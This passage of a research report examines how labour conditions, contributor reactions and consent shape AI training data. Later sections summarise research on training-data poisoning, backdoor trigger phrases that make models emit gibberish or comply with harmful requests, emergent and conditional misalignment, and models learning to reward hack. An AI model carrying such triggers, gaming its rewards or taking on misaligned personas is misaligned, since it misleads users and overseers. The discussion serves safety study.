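Random guesses pull the result towards 50%, so they can shrink a majority but not reverse it, whereas answers that all lean the same way can reverse it. If a share *p* of workers privately prefer A, the majority answer becomes B once the share who always answer B exceeds 1 − 1/(2*p*). That is one worker in six when *p* is 60%, and three in eight when it is 80%. Pressure is therefore most likely to reverse the result on questions that already divide people, which include many questions about values. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't correct the error.

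Real datasets rarely contain many labels for the same pair of answers, so the reward model has to generalise from features that many pairs share, such as a cautious tone. If workers across a project believe that the client likes caution, the reward model will learn to score caution highly. If each worker has a different idea of what the client likes, their errors will partly cancel out and have an effect closer to that of random guesses.

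### Guessing what the client wants

The most detailed evidence on how clients influence labels comes from image annotation. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two annotation firms in 2019, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers there and elsewhere. The Buenos Aires firm hired mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods and paid them the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia firm employed refugees and migrants and mostly paid them per picture.

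One client of the Sofia firm wanted annotators to sort faces by sex, age and ethnicity, using seven ethnic labels that included Caucasian, Chinese and Latino. The researchers kept asking how anyone could tell these things from a photograph. The question surprised the annotator who ran the project, because he thought the client's email contained all the information he needed. The firm's founder said of clients that, when workers were unsure, "we usually obey everything that they say".

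In Buenos Aires, a prospective client let the team devise its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, and this freedom worried them. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," the quality analyst explained. A reviewer recalled an earlier project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She had then concluded that she had been wrong.

A label produced this way records a worker's prediction of the client's opinion. The prediction may be good, and the worker may sincerely share the opinion. Miceli and colleagues found that annotators mostly saw the categories they were given as self-evident and rarely felt that they were imposed. A developer who asked workers whether they felt pressured would therefore miss many pressured labels. The researchers observed people and their workplaces but did not measure how many labels would have been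 different without the client.

Workers who rate chatbots describe more open pressure. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation by Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates answers from Google's chatbot Gemini. When two raters disagreed, they had to meet and reach consensus. One rater said that the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. The final label then depends on who argued harder. This pressure also increases agreement between raters, which many developers use as a sign of quality, so it would make the dataset look better.

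People in insecure jobs have good reason not to argue. GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025 after several had complained about pay differences, according to an AFP report that Casilli reproduces in *New Report by AFP*. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the United States, covers problems including unclear evaluation criteria and loss of access to work. A worker who doesn't know how her employer judges her has more reason to choose the answer that seems safest.

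Google told *The Guardian* that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, the GlobalLogic accounts are evidence of how pressure distorts ratings, but those ratings could affect Gemini only through decisions Google makes after seeing them.

### Judging against the clock

One GlobalLogic rater had 30 minutes for each task when she started. Six months later she had 15 minutes to read, check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more, and she came to doubt the quality of her work. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined the company in 2024, first heard that quality mattered more than quantity. Two months later, she said, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans* quotes an earlier Bloomberg report that raters had as little as three minutes to check an answer,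 on subjects including medication doses and state laws.

Time limits are a bigger problem when raters lack expertise. Google's contractors could once skip questions outside their knowledge, but a guideline from December 2024 required them to rate the parts they understood and add a note. One rater had to check the accuracy of answers in astrophysics and mathematics, though he said he had "no knowledge" of these subjects.

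In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who, with some probability, considers a comparison carefully and answers according to her preference, and otherwise picks at random. They cite estimates that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noisy. Companies can't check the labels against an answer key, because two careful people may prefer different answers, so the paper proposes checking whether each annotator's choices are consistent. This should catch someone who guesses, but an annotator who always picks what the client seems to want would pass easily.

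People in a hurry probably rely on whatever they can judge at a glance, such as length, neat formatting or a confident tone, rather than choosing at random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which lists time pressure among the conditions that shape preference labels, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Such a label measures how good an answer looks after a minute. Because this bias is systematic, it can reverse a gap in scores, as the client's supposed answer did.

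*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human feedback increased people's approval of a model's answers without necessarily making the answers more correct, and that people became more likely to accept wrong answers. The experiment didn't compare hurried raters with unhurried ones, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from time pressure.

Higher pay alone may not produce more careful labels. In experiments published in 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that crowd workers who earned more per task did more tasks but did them no better. Chien-Ju Ho and his colleagues later found that bonuses for good work improved quality in tasks where effort makes a difference, such as proofreading. But awarding these bonuses requires a standard for judging the work. When workers compare two answers to a moral question, that standard is often a reviewer's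 opinion, so a bonus may give them more reason to guess what the reviewer thinks.

Some random answers come from resentment. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor for several AI companies who either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this had much effect, because hundreds of other people rate the same material. The example supports that view up to a point, since A would still win 54% of the time if 30% of workers reversed their preferences.

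### Exhaustion and harmful material

Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, took a job at GlobalLogic expecting to write. Instead, she rated AI output, and eventually she worked only on violent and sexual material. The job title and description had not mentioned such material, and she says nobody asked her to sign a consent form. She had ten minutes for each task, and told *The Guardian* that the pressure led to anxiety and panic attacks.

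Many of the workers who handle such material earn far less. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* describes how OpenAI used outsourced labour in Kenya to build a detector for toxic text. The detector learned from examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse that people had to read and label. According to the AFP report, an association of data labellers in Kenya is now asking for contracts that guarantee fair pay, the right to take breaks, and psychological support for people exposed to harmful content.

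These accounts document harm to workers, which is a matter of justice whether or not it affects the labels. Its effect on the labels is less clear and could go in either direction. Someone who reads about violence all day may get used to it and mark a cruel passage as mild. Another reader may become more sensitive and mark harmless passages as dangerous, or click whatever removes the text from the screen fastest. In each case, the label reflects the reader's state at that moment as well as the passage. If most labellers got used to the material, a detector trained on their labels would rate cruel passages as too mild, but none of these reports compares labels from the start and end of a shift.

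Ordinary tiredness may matter too. The Chinese-language article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who lost her content marketing work to ChatGPT. She joined Mercor, a company that sells training data, and agreed to install monitoring software on her computer. Mercor cancelled her first project within days. It then offered her another, which began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. The task included judging whether a chatbot had used a suitable tone. She could legally have refused, but she was saving the first and last months' rent she needed to get a flat, and the cancellation had left her with nothing to rely on.

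### Handing the task to a chatbot

A worker short of time can also ask a chatbot for the answer. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise abstracts. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and a classifier that recognises machine-written text that 33–46% had used a language model. Summarising is especially easy to hand over to a chatbot, so the figure may not apply to comparisons. Far more people also use chatbots now than in 2023.

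More recent evidence concerns preference work directly but doesn't show how common AI use is. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects in 2026, and all said reviewers were not allowed to use AI. One reported seeing colleagues use it "all the time" and lose their jobs for it. Another admitted using it because they felt no joy in the work and wanted "a little boost". Mercor, which employed two of the three, says it removes anyone it catches using AI.

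When a worker uses a chatbot to choose a label, the label measures the chatbot's preference, which depends partly on what the worker typed. If many workers use the same chatbot, its preferences shift the data in the same direction, whereas the workers' own preferences would have varied. A developer could then train a new model on an older model's preferences while believing that the labels came from thousands of people.

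Labels from a chatbot might still be good. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, tested ChatGPT on 6,183 tweets and news articles. On average, it was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at tasks such as identifying a text's topic or the position it takes. But experts can check accuracy on those tasks by applying set definitions. If a developer wants to know which of two replies people would prefer to receive from a friend, a chatbot can at best predict their preference.

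### Labels from people who cannot refuse or do not know

Some labellers are less free than contractors. Inmates in Finland have classified business news for technology companies, for instance by deciding whether an article that mentions "apple" is about the company or the fruit. Officials describe the work as voluntary, but an inmate's alternatives are other prison activities at prison wages. In China, some vocational colleges have sent students to label data in internships required for graduation.

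The effect on a model depends on what coerced or pressured workers label. If they have to decide whether an article is about a fruit, there is a right answer. A bored inmate can give it as well as an enthusiast can, and an employer can check it. Coercion may cause more mistakes in such a task, but it doesn't push them in any obvious direction. It would be more worrying if students who needed a supervisor's signature had to judge which reply to a political question was better.

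Most people who have used the web have labelled data without meaning to. A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to tell people from programs. In a version called reCAPTCHA, introduced in 2007, users typed two distorted words. The answer to one word was already known, and that word served as the test. The other was a word from a scanned book or newspaper that software had failed to read, and users' answers supplied the text. Later versions asked people to pick out photographs with street signs or traffic lights.

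Few users knew that they were doing this work, and refusing meant giving up on the page they wanted. Yet the word transcriptions were more than 99% accurate. Lack of consent therefore doesn't make a label inaccurate by itself, at least where the person can see the right answer and has no reason to give another. The photographs are less clear-cut, because someone who wonders whether the pole counts as part of the traffic light is trying to work out which answer the system will accept, much like the team at the petrol station.

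### A dataset built on informed participation

The participants in PRISM, a dataset Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, knew what they were contributing to. The researchers paid 1,500 people born or living in 75 countries to describe what they wanted from AI and then talk to 21 language models. Participants chose what to say, including on subjects they considered important or controversial, and rated the replies by their own standards. The dataset links each of its 8,011 conversations to a profile of the participant, so a developer can see who disagrees with whom and need not train on an average.

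PRISM's labels come much closer to recording people's own judgements. Participants had no client to satisfy, though they knew researchers would read their ratings, which may have influenced them. But PRISM recruited participants through an online research platform and the conversations are in English, so it excludes people without internet access or a working knowledge of English. It probably also includes few people who distrust AI too much to help with it. Data labellers in Nairobi or Buenos Aires may be less likely to appear in a study like this than the people who use the chatbots they help train.

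### Whether strict instructions are the point

A developer might reply that none of this is a problem, because it never wanted the workers' own values. A company that sells a chatbot wants consistent behaviour, and gets it by telling workers exactly what to reward. On this view, the 30% in the worked example who chose B for the client's sake were doing their job properly, and the errors came from everyone else.

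Whether that is right depends on what the labels are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide independent evidence (about facts or about what the community thinks), or decide with some authority as representatives of the public. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, clearly gave annotators the first role. The researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and selected workers using agreement with their own labels, with a soft threshold of 75%. Anthropic's researchers, in a paper from the same year, mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A worker who deferred to the researchers' judgement would therefore have been doing what the OpenAI project required, but would have been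 making a mistake in the Anthropic one.

Clear instructions can also increase agreement among annotators without threats. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had them all judge whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.20 among annotators who gave their personal view, 0.15 among those given only a short definition, and 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let outsiders see the chosen belief and object to it.

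The reply therefore works for instructions the developer has chosen and disclosed to workers. A worker who follows these instructions knows she is applying someone else's standard, and so does anyone who uses the label.

Labels that workers give out of fear are unreliable, because fear makes workers follow rules that nobody wrote. A worker who picks the answer she thinks the client wants may be wrong, and the client can't tell that she was guessing. GlobalLogic's raters said that they received as little information as possible and that their guidelines changed too fast for anyone to apply them consistently. A short enough deadline may also lead raters to reward whatever looks convincing after three minutes, which no developer would deliberately tell them to do.

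Many real instructions fall between a strict rule and a free choice. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) quotes a guide for contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. Under the guide, the style should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". A rater has to decide how warm is appropriate, and may not know whether to go by her own taste, the public's or OpenAI's. Coyne argues that vague instructions produce labels that mix all three, and may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. A rater who fears losing the job will probably go by her best guess at OpenAI's taste.

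None of these studies compared two otherwise identical models, one trained on labels from workers who felt free to disagree and the other on labels from workers who did not. Outsiders can't easily make this comparison with existing data. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documents for six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, from five companies. He found little about how the companies select and train annotators, and found that recent documents don't disclose how the companies collected human feedback.

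An experiment now under way could supply some of the missing evidence. In *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) plan to recruit about 3,000 Americans for tasks that include data labelling. They randomly vary the basic pay, the bonus, the technical barriers to using AI and the penalties for using it. The main outcomes are how often people use AI and how well they perform. The trial is due to end on December 31, 2026, and its registration mentions no plan to train a model on the labels.

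## How contributors respond when their work is taken for training

Paid labellers usually know what their work is for. People who post photographs or answer questions online often find out only later that a developer has trained an AI on their work. They can't undo the training, but they can change what they post next, and so change what later models learn from.

The website's owner usually decides whether to opt out of crawling. Some contributors leave the site, with or without deleting their old posts. Others stay but contribute less, or contribute different things. A few deliberately corrupt what companies collect, much as Twitter users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Leaving or contributing less changes whose work a dataset contains, which is a form of selection bias. Altered or corrupted contributions change the content even if everybody stays.

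### What photographers did at Unsplash

The best evidence comes from Unsplash, a stock photography site with about six million images. In August 2020 it released a dataset describing 25,000 of its nature photographs. Anyone could use the dataset, including to train commercial AI. The photographers were not paid and could opt out only by deleting their pictures or accounts.

*Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared 8,298 photographers who had at least one picture in Unsplash's dataset with 3,754 who had a picture that qualified but was not included. A picture qualified if Unsplash's editors had selected it to feature and software was more than 90% confident that it showed nature. Unsplash's database query stopped at 25,000 pictures without sorting them, so inclusion depended largely on how the database stored them. A picture's age and popularity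 did not predict its place in the list.

This was close to a lottery for pictures, but less so for people, because someone with fifty qualifying pictures had more chances than someone with one. Before the release, the affected photographers uploaded about three pictures a month and the comparison group about one. The researchers therefore compared changes rather than levels:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

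Anything that changes both groups' uploads by the same amount cancels out. The remaining difference is the effect of inclusion, provided that the groups' uploads would otherwise have moved in parallel. They had done so for the 18 months before the dataset was created, and a gap opened right afterward.

The affected photographers then uploaded 1.1 fewer pictures a month than expected, a drop of 38%. The drop was 22% for photographers with one picture in the dataset and 45% for those with several. The overall drop grew from about 35% to 49% after August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion became public. Photographers who advertised themselves as available for hire cut their uploads by 1.6 pictures a month, compared with 0.7 for the others.

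One reason for caution is that the affected group uploaded more pictures to begin with. If a general slump had cut everyone's uploads by a third, the affected group would have lost one picture a month and the other group a third of a picture, and the formula would have included the difference in the dataset's estimated effect. An analysis based on proportional changes gave broadly similar results, but a few very heavy uploaders strongly influenced it.

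Few photographers left the site altogether. About 96.2% of the comparison accounts still had pictures on it in May 2023, and having pictures in the dataset lowered that share by only 0.8 percentage points. Pictures in the dataset were about two percentage points more likely than others to remain online, perhaps because photographers wanted to keep up work that editors had featured.

The photographers apparently didn't give up photography. Peukert and colleagues found no change in the Instagram activity of 1,084 users, although the researchers could see only each person's 20 latest posts. Affected photographers were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service whose licence forbids use for machine learning. Some people who object to one use of their work may therefore keep supplying it on other terms.

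New pictures from the affected group also became about 5% less varied and 30% less novel, relative to the comparison group. The researchers measured this by comparing the keywords photographers gave their new pictures with those on the site's older pictures. Individual photographers hardly changed what they uploaded, and most of the shift came from a change in who was still uploading. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a business school's 2026 summary of the study, gives smaller estimates for the three years after the release, with variety down about 4% and repetition up 2.5%.

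### What the photographers had agreed to

Unsplash's licence already let anyone use the pictures for free and without asking, even commercially. The photographers had accepted this, but many had probably never thought about AI. Their reaction suggests they saw training as a different kind of use, even though the licence covered it.

The study can't show that asking first would have prevented the drop, because Unsplash asked nobody. It compares people whose work became freely available for commercial AI with those whose work did not. Unsplash also released data on its whole catalogue for non-commercial research, so the comparison group had some exposure too. A photographer who feared competition from image generators might have cut back just as much if asked first.

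Esade notes that the researchers did not ask photographers for their reasons. They also had no direct measure of who knew about the dataset, which Unsplash announced on its blog and in a newsletter that users received by default. The larger drop among people with several pictures in the dataset suggests that many knew.

The dataset affected only about 4% of Unsplash's photographers. Peukert and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that releasing the whole catalogue for commercial AI would have cut the flow of new pictures by 39%. This assumes that people react the same way when everyone's work is included. They might not, because someone who feels singled out when a company picks her pictures may feel resigned when it takes everybody's.

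### Reluctance and protest on other platforms

Leaving a platform to avoid AI training is harder for someone who has spent years helping to run a community there than for a photographer who can fairly easily post elsewhere. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025), based on interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, describes a "reluctant data contributor" who would withdraw from training if given enough information and a real choice. One volunteer moderator, given the name Sabrina in the paper, called herself "a reluctant participant in this". She knew that language models learned from her platform, but her only options were to accept this or leave the community.

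The interviewees came partly from advocacy mailing lists and moderator forums, so the interviews can't show how common this reluctance is. But Sabrina's situation explains why people who object may keep contributing. Her posts would look the same in a dataset as a willing contributor's, and a developer who took continued activity as a sign of consent would be wrong about her.

Open protests have been hard to interpret. In 2023, moderators made more than 8,000 Reddit forums private. Ajmani and colleagues describe this as a protest against Reddit's data relationships with AI companies. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) attributes it to the end of free access to Reddit's programming interface, a change that shut down most outside apps, including many that moderators relied on. Reddit replaced moderators of large forums who refused to reopen them. Stack Overflow's moderators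 went on strike the same year, but over a rule that stopped them from removing AI-generated content. They won the right to remove it, which probably improved the quality of later training data more than a boycott would have.

In 2024, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, faced a protest more directly about training after it made a deal with OpenAI. Some users deleted their old answers or replaced them with gibberish, and the company suspended their accounts. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reports that the site's terms make contributions "perpetually and irrevocably licensed to Stack Overflow". The chief executive put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. He had an interest in a low figure, but even ten times as many would be a tiny share. yagmoth555, a moderator on the related site Server Fault, wrote that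 staff had told moderators to suspend first offenders for 30 days, and that downloadable copies of the site's data already existed.

A contributor has little bargaining power if the company keeps her work after she leaves. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) show this in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, using an economic model in which creators who leave a platform take their training data with them. The threat of leaving forces the platform to protect their sales. If the platform has to pay them for training data instead, it can let AI take over all of a weaker creator's sales while she keeps supplying data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that leaving matters less where a platform has perpetual rights to old work, as Stack Overflow says it has.

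*Data strike* is the usual term for an organised refusal to supply data. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* distinguishes it from giving data to a competitor and from manipulating data. The guide concedes that larger training sets have made strikes by small groups less effective, since one person's data among ten million people's hardly affects a model's accuracy. It says strikes have more power when they withhold scarce material, such as the work of the few experts in a narrow field or the judgements that companies need to evaluate their models.

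### Corrupting what companies collect

Some contributors try to make their work useless or harmful to a model. Artists can use Glaze, which alters an image slightly to stop a model from copying their style, or Nightshade, which alters it to mislead a model about what the image shows. Website owners can send AI crawlers into a maze of worthless generated pages, or give them text and code with deliberate errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release. It also cites work showing that such image protections weaken once the people training models adapt.

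Researchers searched 931,640 Reddit posts and found 3,312 that proposed, shared or discussed a concrete action against AI. Only 4.6% of these concerned data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, but that figure leaves out most posts about Nightshade, which they counted with other image tools. The developer of one poisoning service had written more than half the posts in a forum devoted to it. Deliberate corruption may therefore depend on a few committed people, though each can produce a great deal of text.

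Some of this text gets past filters. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and one page in FineWeb, a filtered dataset made from that archive. They also checked code from the poisoning service by hand and found errors in 66.5% of the samples. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a standard filter, close to the 95.0% for ordinary code, because the filter mostly tested whether a file looked like proper code, not whether it was correct. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, conclude that poisoned text could also feasibly enter training data through public discussion areas on websites.

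In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to affect all of them, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

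The documents made these models produce gibberish when they met a particular trigger phrase, but the models otherwise wrote normally. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, a model learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, but kept refusing the same kinds of request without one. This is closer to a change in values, because this report counts refusal as part of a model's values, but the change was limited to requests with the trigger. In another test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the planted behaviour.

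Some simple arithmetic suggests why a trigger needs so few documents. A model trained to predict text learns roughly how often each continuation follows a given context. If *n* planted documents put one continuation after a context, and *N* ordinary documents put something else there, the planted share is

*n* / (*n* + *N*)

An invented trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so the added documents make up 100% of the passages containing it, however large the corpus. If a million ordinary passages discussed whether to lie to a friend, 250 added documents recommending it would make up only 0.025% of the passages on that question. This is a simplification, because models also generalise between contexts. Souly and colleagues designed their attacks to leave other behaviour alone, so their results neither rule out a broader change nor provide evidence that 250 documents could cause one.

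The 564 documents that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl aren't comparable to the 250 in the experiment. The experimental documents all taught the same response to the same phrase, while the Common Crawl pages contained assorted errors and nonsense, which threaten a model's accuracy more directly than its values.

### How much could reach a model's values

None of these studies measured the values of a model trained on data from contributors who had reacted to earlier training. The Unsplash study measured contributors and the keywords on their pictures, and we could infer little about how a model treats people from a shortage of unusual landscapes. For text, the effect on a model's values would depend on which contributors cut back and how much older text the developer still has.

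Suppose that 20% of the writing on a forum comes from people who distrust large companies, and that they cut their output by 40% when they learn about AI training, while nobody else changes. Their share of new posts falls to 12/92, or 13%. What a model learns from also depends on the mixture of old and new posts:

| Share of posts from before the reaction, had nobody cut back | Distrustful writers' share of the whole dataset |
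|---|---|
| 90% | 19.4% |
| 50% | 16.7% |
| None | 13.0% |

A developer who keeps a large archive would barely notice the change at first, and contributors can't easily shrink an archive, as the copies of Stack Overflow show. The effect would grow as new text replaced old, or if the developer preferred recent posts, and quality filters couldn't replace posts that were never written.

Fine-tuning has less of this protection because it often uses small sets of recent work from few people. A former annotator whom Ajmani and colleagues call Katie stopped to think about her work when she was asked to tag photographs of border crossings, and she later became a data rights activist. If people like her refuse such tasks, the labels come from people who don't mind how they are used, and who may also judge the material differently. For example, if 50 labellers would split 30 to 20 on a question and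 11 of the 30 refused to take part, the other side would win 20 to 19.

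## What a model learns when permission is visible in its training data

Consent can affect a model only through its training data. Some of that text states whether the people in it agreed to share it, and a model can learn from those statements as it does from any other text.

The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments in which the assistant solves the same tasks, sometimes with identical answers, but the examples differ in whether anyone asks for or gives permission. Several of these experiments measured the trained models' values rather than their knowledge.

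### The same code with and without a request

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user wants help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a broader set of 48.

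Betley's team also trained models on two comparison datasets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it wrote the same insecure code as before, but the user had explicitly requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned on the standard questions, which include "How do I make a quick buck?"

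The teaching dataset is the most informative because the assistant's answers were unchanged. A programmer who puts a security hole in a customer's website is careless or dishonest, but one who writes the same hole for a lesson is neither. The models apparently picked up something like this difference from a sentence or two in the user's message.

Nadaf describes two explanations for emergent misalignment. The first, inference, is that the training examples are evidence about the kind of author who would write them, and the model becomes more like that author in everything it does. The second, accumulation, is that the changes that help a model write bad code also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. Nadaf tested both explanations on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, and found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes a reckless speaker from a cautious one even when both say the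 same words. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. This favours the inference explanation, although the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data.

If the inference account is right, permission could matter for personal data as well. Someone who repeats a friend's diagnosis at dinner seems like a different sort of person depending on whether the friend has said she doesn't mind.

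### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Developers can use the same effect deliberately. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to each training example that asked for the trait they did not want, then removed the instruction when they tested the model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without the instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English when tested but still often used capitals.

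The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code example nearly eliminated the broad misbehaviour on standard questions, although the model still wrote insecure code. The same sentence worked for a dataset of reward hacking, in which the assistant games how its work is scored. It also worked for a dataset of odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which had made models somewhat misaligned too.

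Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model. The loss that training reduces gives a rough idea of how this could work. If a model assigns probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, a training step pushes that token's score up in proportion to

1 − *p*

In an invented example, a model gives a flawed line of code a probability of 0.02 after an ordinary request and 0.70 after an instruction to write flawed code. Training pushes the model toward that line in proportion to one minus its probability, so the instruction reduces the push from 0.98 to 0.30. The model still learns from the example, but less of what it learns is a general willingness to write flawed code.

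An instruction has to describe the behaviour for this to work. A control prompt with nearly the same wording that didn't mention errors in the code did not prevent emergent misalignment. But the model can learn what an instruction means from earlier training. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". When the model was later trained on Spanish text in capitals, the Bob prompt suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak it. The Alice prompt had a weaker effect on capitals.

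The effect of a notice such as "the speakers did not agree to this recording" would presumably depend on earlier training in the same way. It would come from what the model already associates with secret recordings, and a model without those associations might treat the notice like a meaningless code.

Tan and colleagues also interpret the teaching dataset as an accidental case of inoculation. Models trained on it wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original dataset, so the request for teaching material did not stop them learning the narrow habit. But telling these models "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" before unrelated questions brought back a small amount of broad misbehaviour. The original model did not misbehave when given the same sentence.

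### When the classroom context returns

Dubiński and colleagues examined this more systematically by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset seven times with different random seeds. The models gave almost no misaligned answers when asked the standard questions plainly, as in the original study. When the researchers presented each question as material for a class and added a note saying that the answer contained no intentional errors and was for legitimate purposes, the models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average. For example, one answer to a question about gender roles said that women belong in the kitchen.

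Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers with either kind of prompt, so the classroom wording alone does not explain the misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues call the misbehaviour conditional misalignment because it appears only when the prompt resembles the training context. The effect was not clear in GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom prompt and 0.4% with a template that resembled a coding task.

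Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave is *a* in ordinary conversation and *a* + *c* when the prompt resembles the training data. If every training example contains a request for teaching material, the loss depends only on the sum *a* + *c*, so training does not determine *a* and *c* separately. Similarly, in the ultimatum game, researchers could not tell from choices made under observation whether players had a taste for fairness or were trying to teach. The usual test missed the problem because standard questions measure only *a*, which may be close to zero even when *c* is not.

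Inoculation prompts leave similar traces, and the cues that bring the behaviour back can be hard to guess. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, training taught models to claim to be Hitler when a question used a particular format. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training largely prevented this when the test prompt had no instruction. When the test prompt included the same instruction, nearly every reply claimed to be Hitler, compared with 31% from models trained without inoculation. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many cases.

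That last result complicates any plan to mark training data with consent statements. "The speakers agreed" and "the speakers did not agree" share most of their words, so a model might learn to behave differently whenever a prompt mentions agreement, whether the prompt affirms or denies it.

How much misalignment remains depends on the conditions of training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer wrongly. When they later used the same instruction with the standard questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. Anthropic has used inoculation prompts in training its Claude models, and Dubiński and colleagues cite its report of a 75–90% reduction in emergent misalignment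 from reward hacking. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), this reduction occurred even though the models still learned to reward hack.

Nadaf's results are another reason for caution, because permission measurably affected the direction of training but did not make the Qwen model's answers any safer. On the same code, the first training step moved the model slightly more towards misaligned answers when nobody had requested the flaws than when the user wanted them for teaching. The difference was about 7% of the total movement and was in the expected direction in 69% of 75 groups of questions. After 375 steps, however, the models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, against 1.8–5.2% for those trained on the original data.

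The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the original comparison suggested. A request in the text can change what a model learns from identical answers. In GPT-4.1, it largely confined the misbehaviour to contexts like the one in training but did not eliminate it, and in a smaller model it gave no visible protection.

### Assistants that ask before looking

*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) came closer to consent as this report defines it than the coding experiments did, because it studied permission to use private information rather than permission to give a bad answer. It measured contextual privacy, the ability to judge whether passing on information fits the setting in which someone shared it. For example, a doctor may tell a nurse about a patient's illness, but not the patient's employer.

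The researchers created 3,000 requests to an office assistant, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document, and used GPT-4o-mini to write two answers to each that solved the task equally well. In one, the assistant asked the user to confirm before it opened emails, files or logs from elsewhere. In the other, it used whatever available material it judged relevant, without asking. The second set of answers contained no explicit privacy violations, since using the material was appropriate for an assistant in that role.

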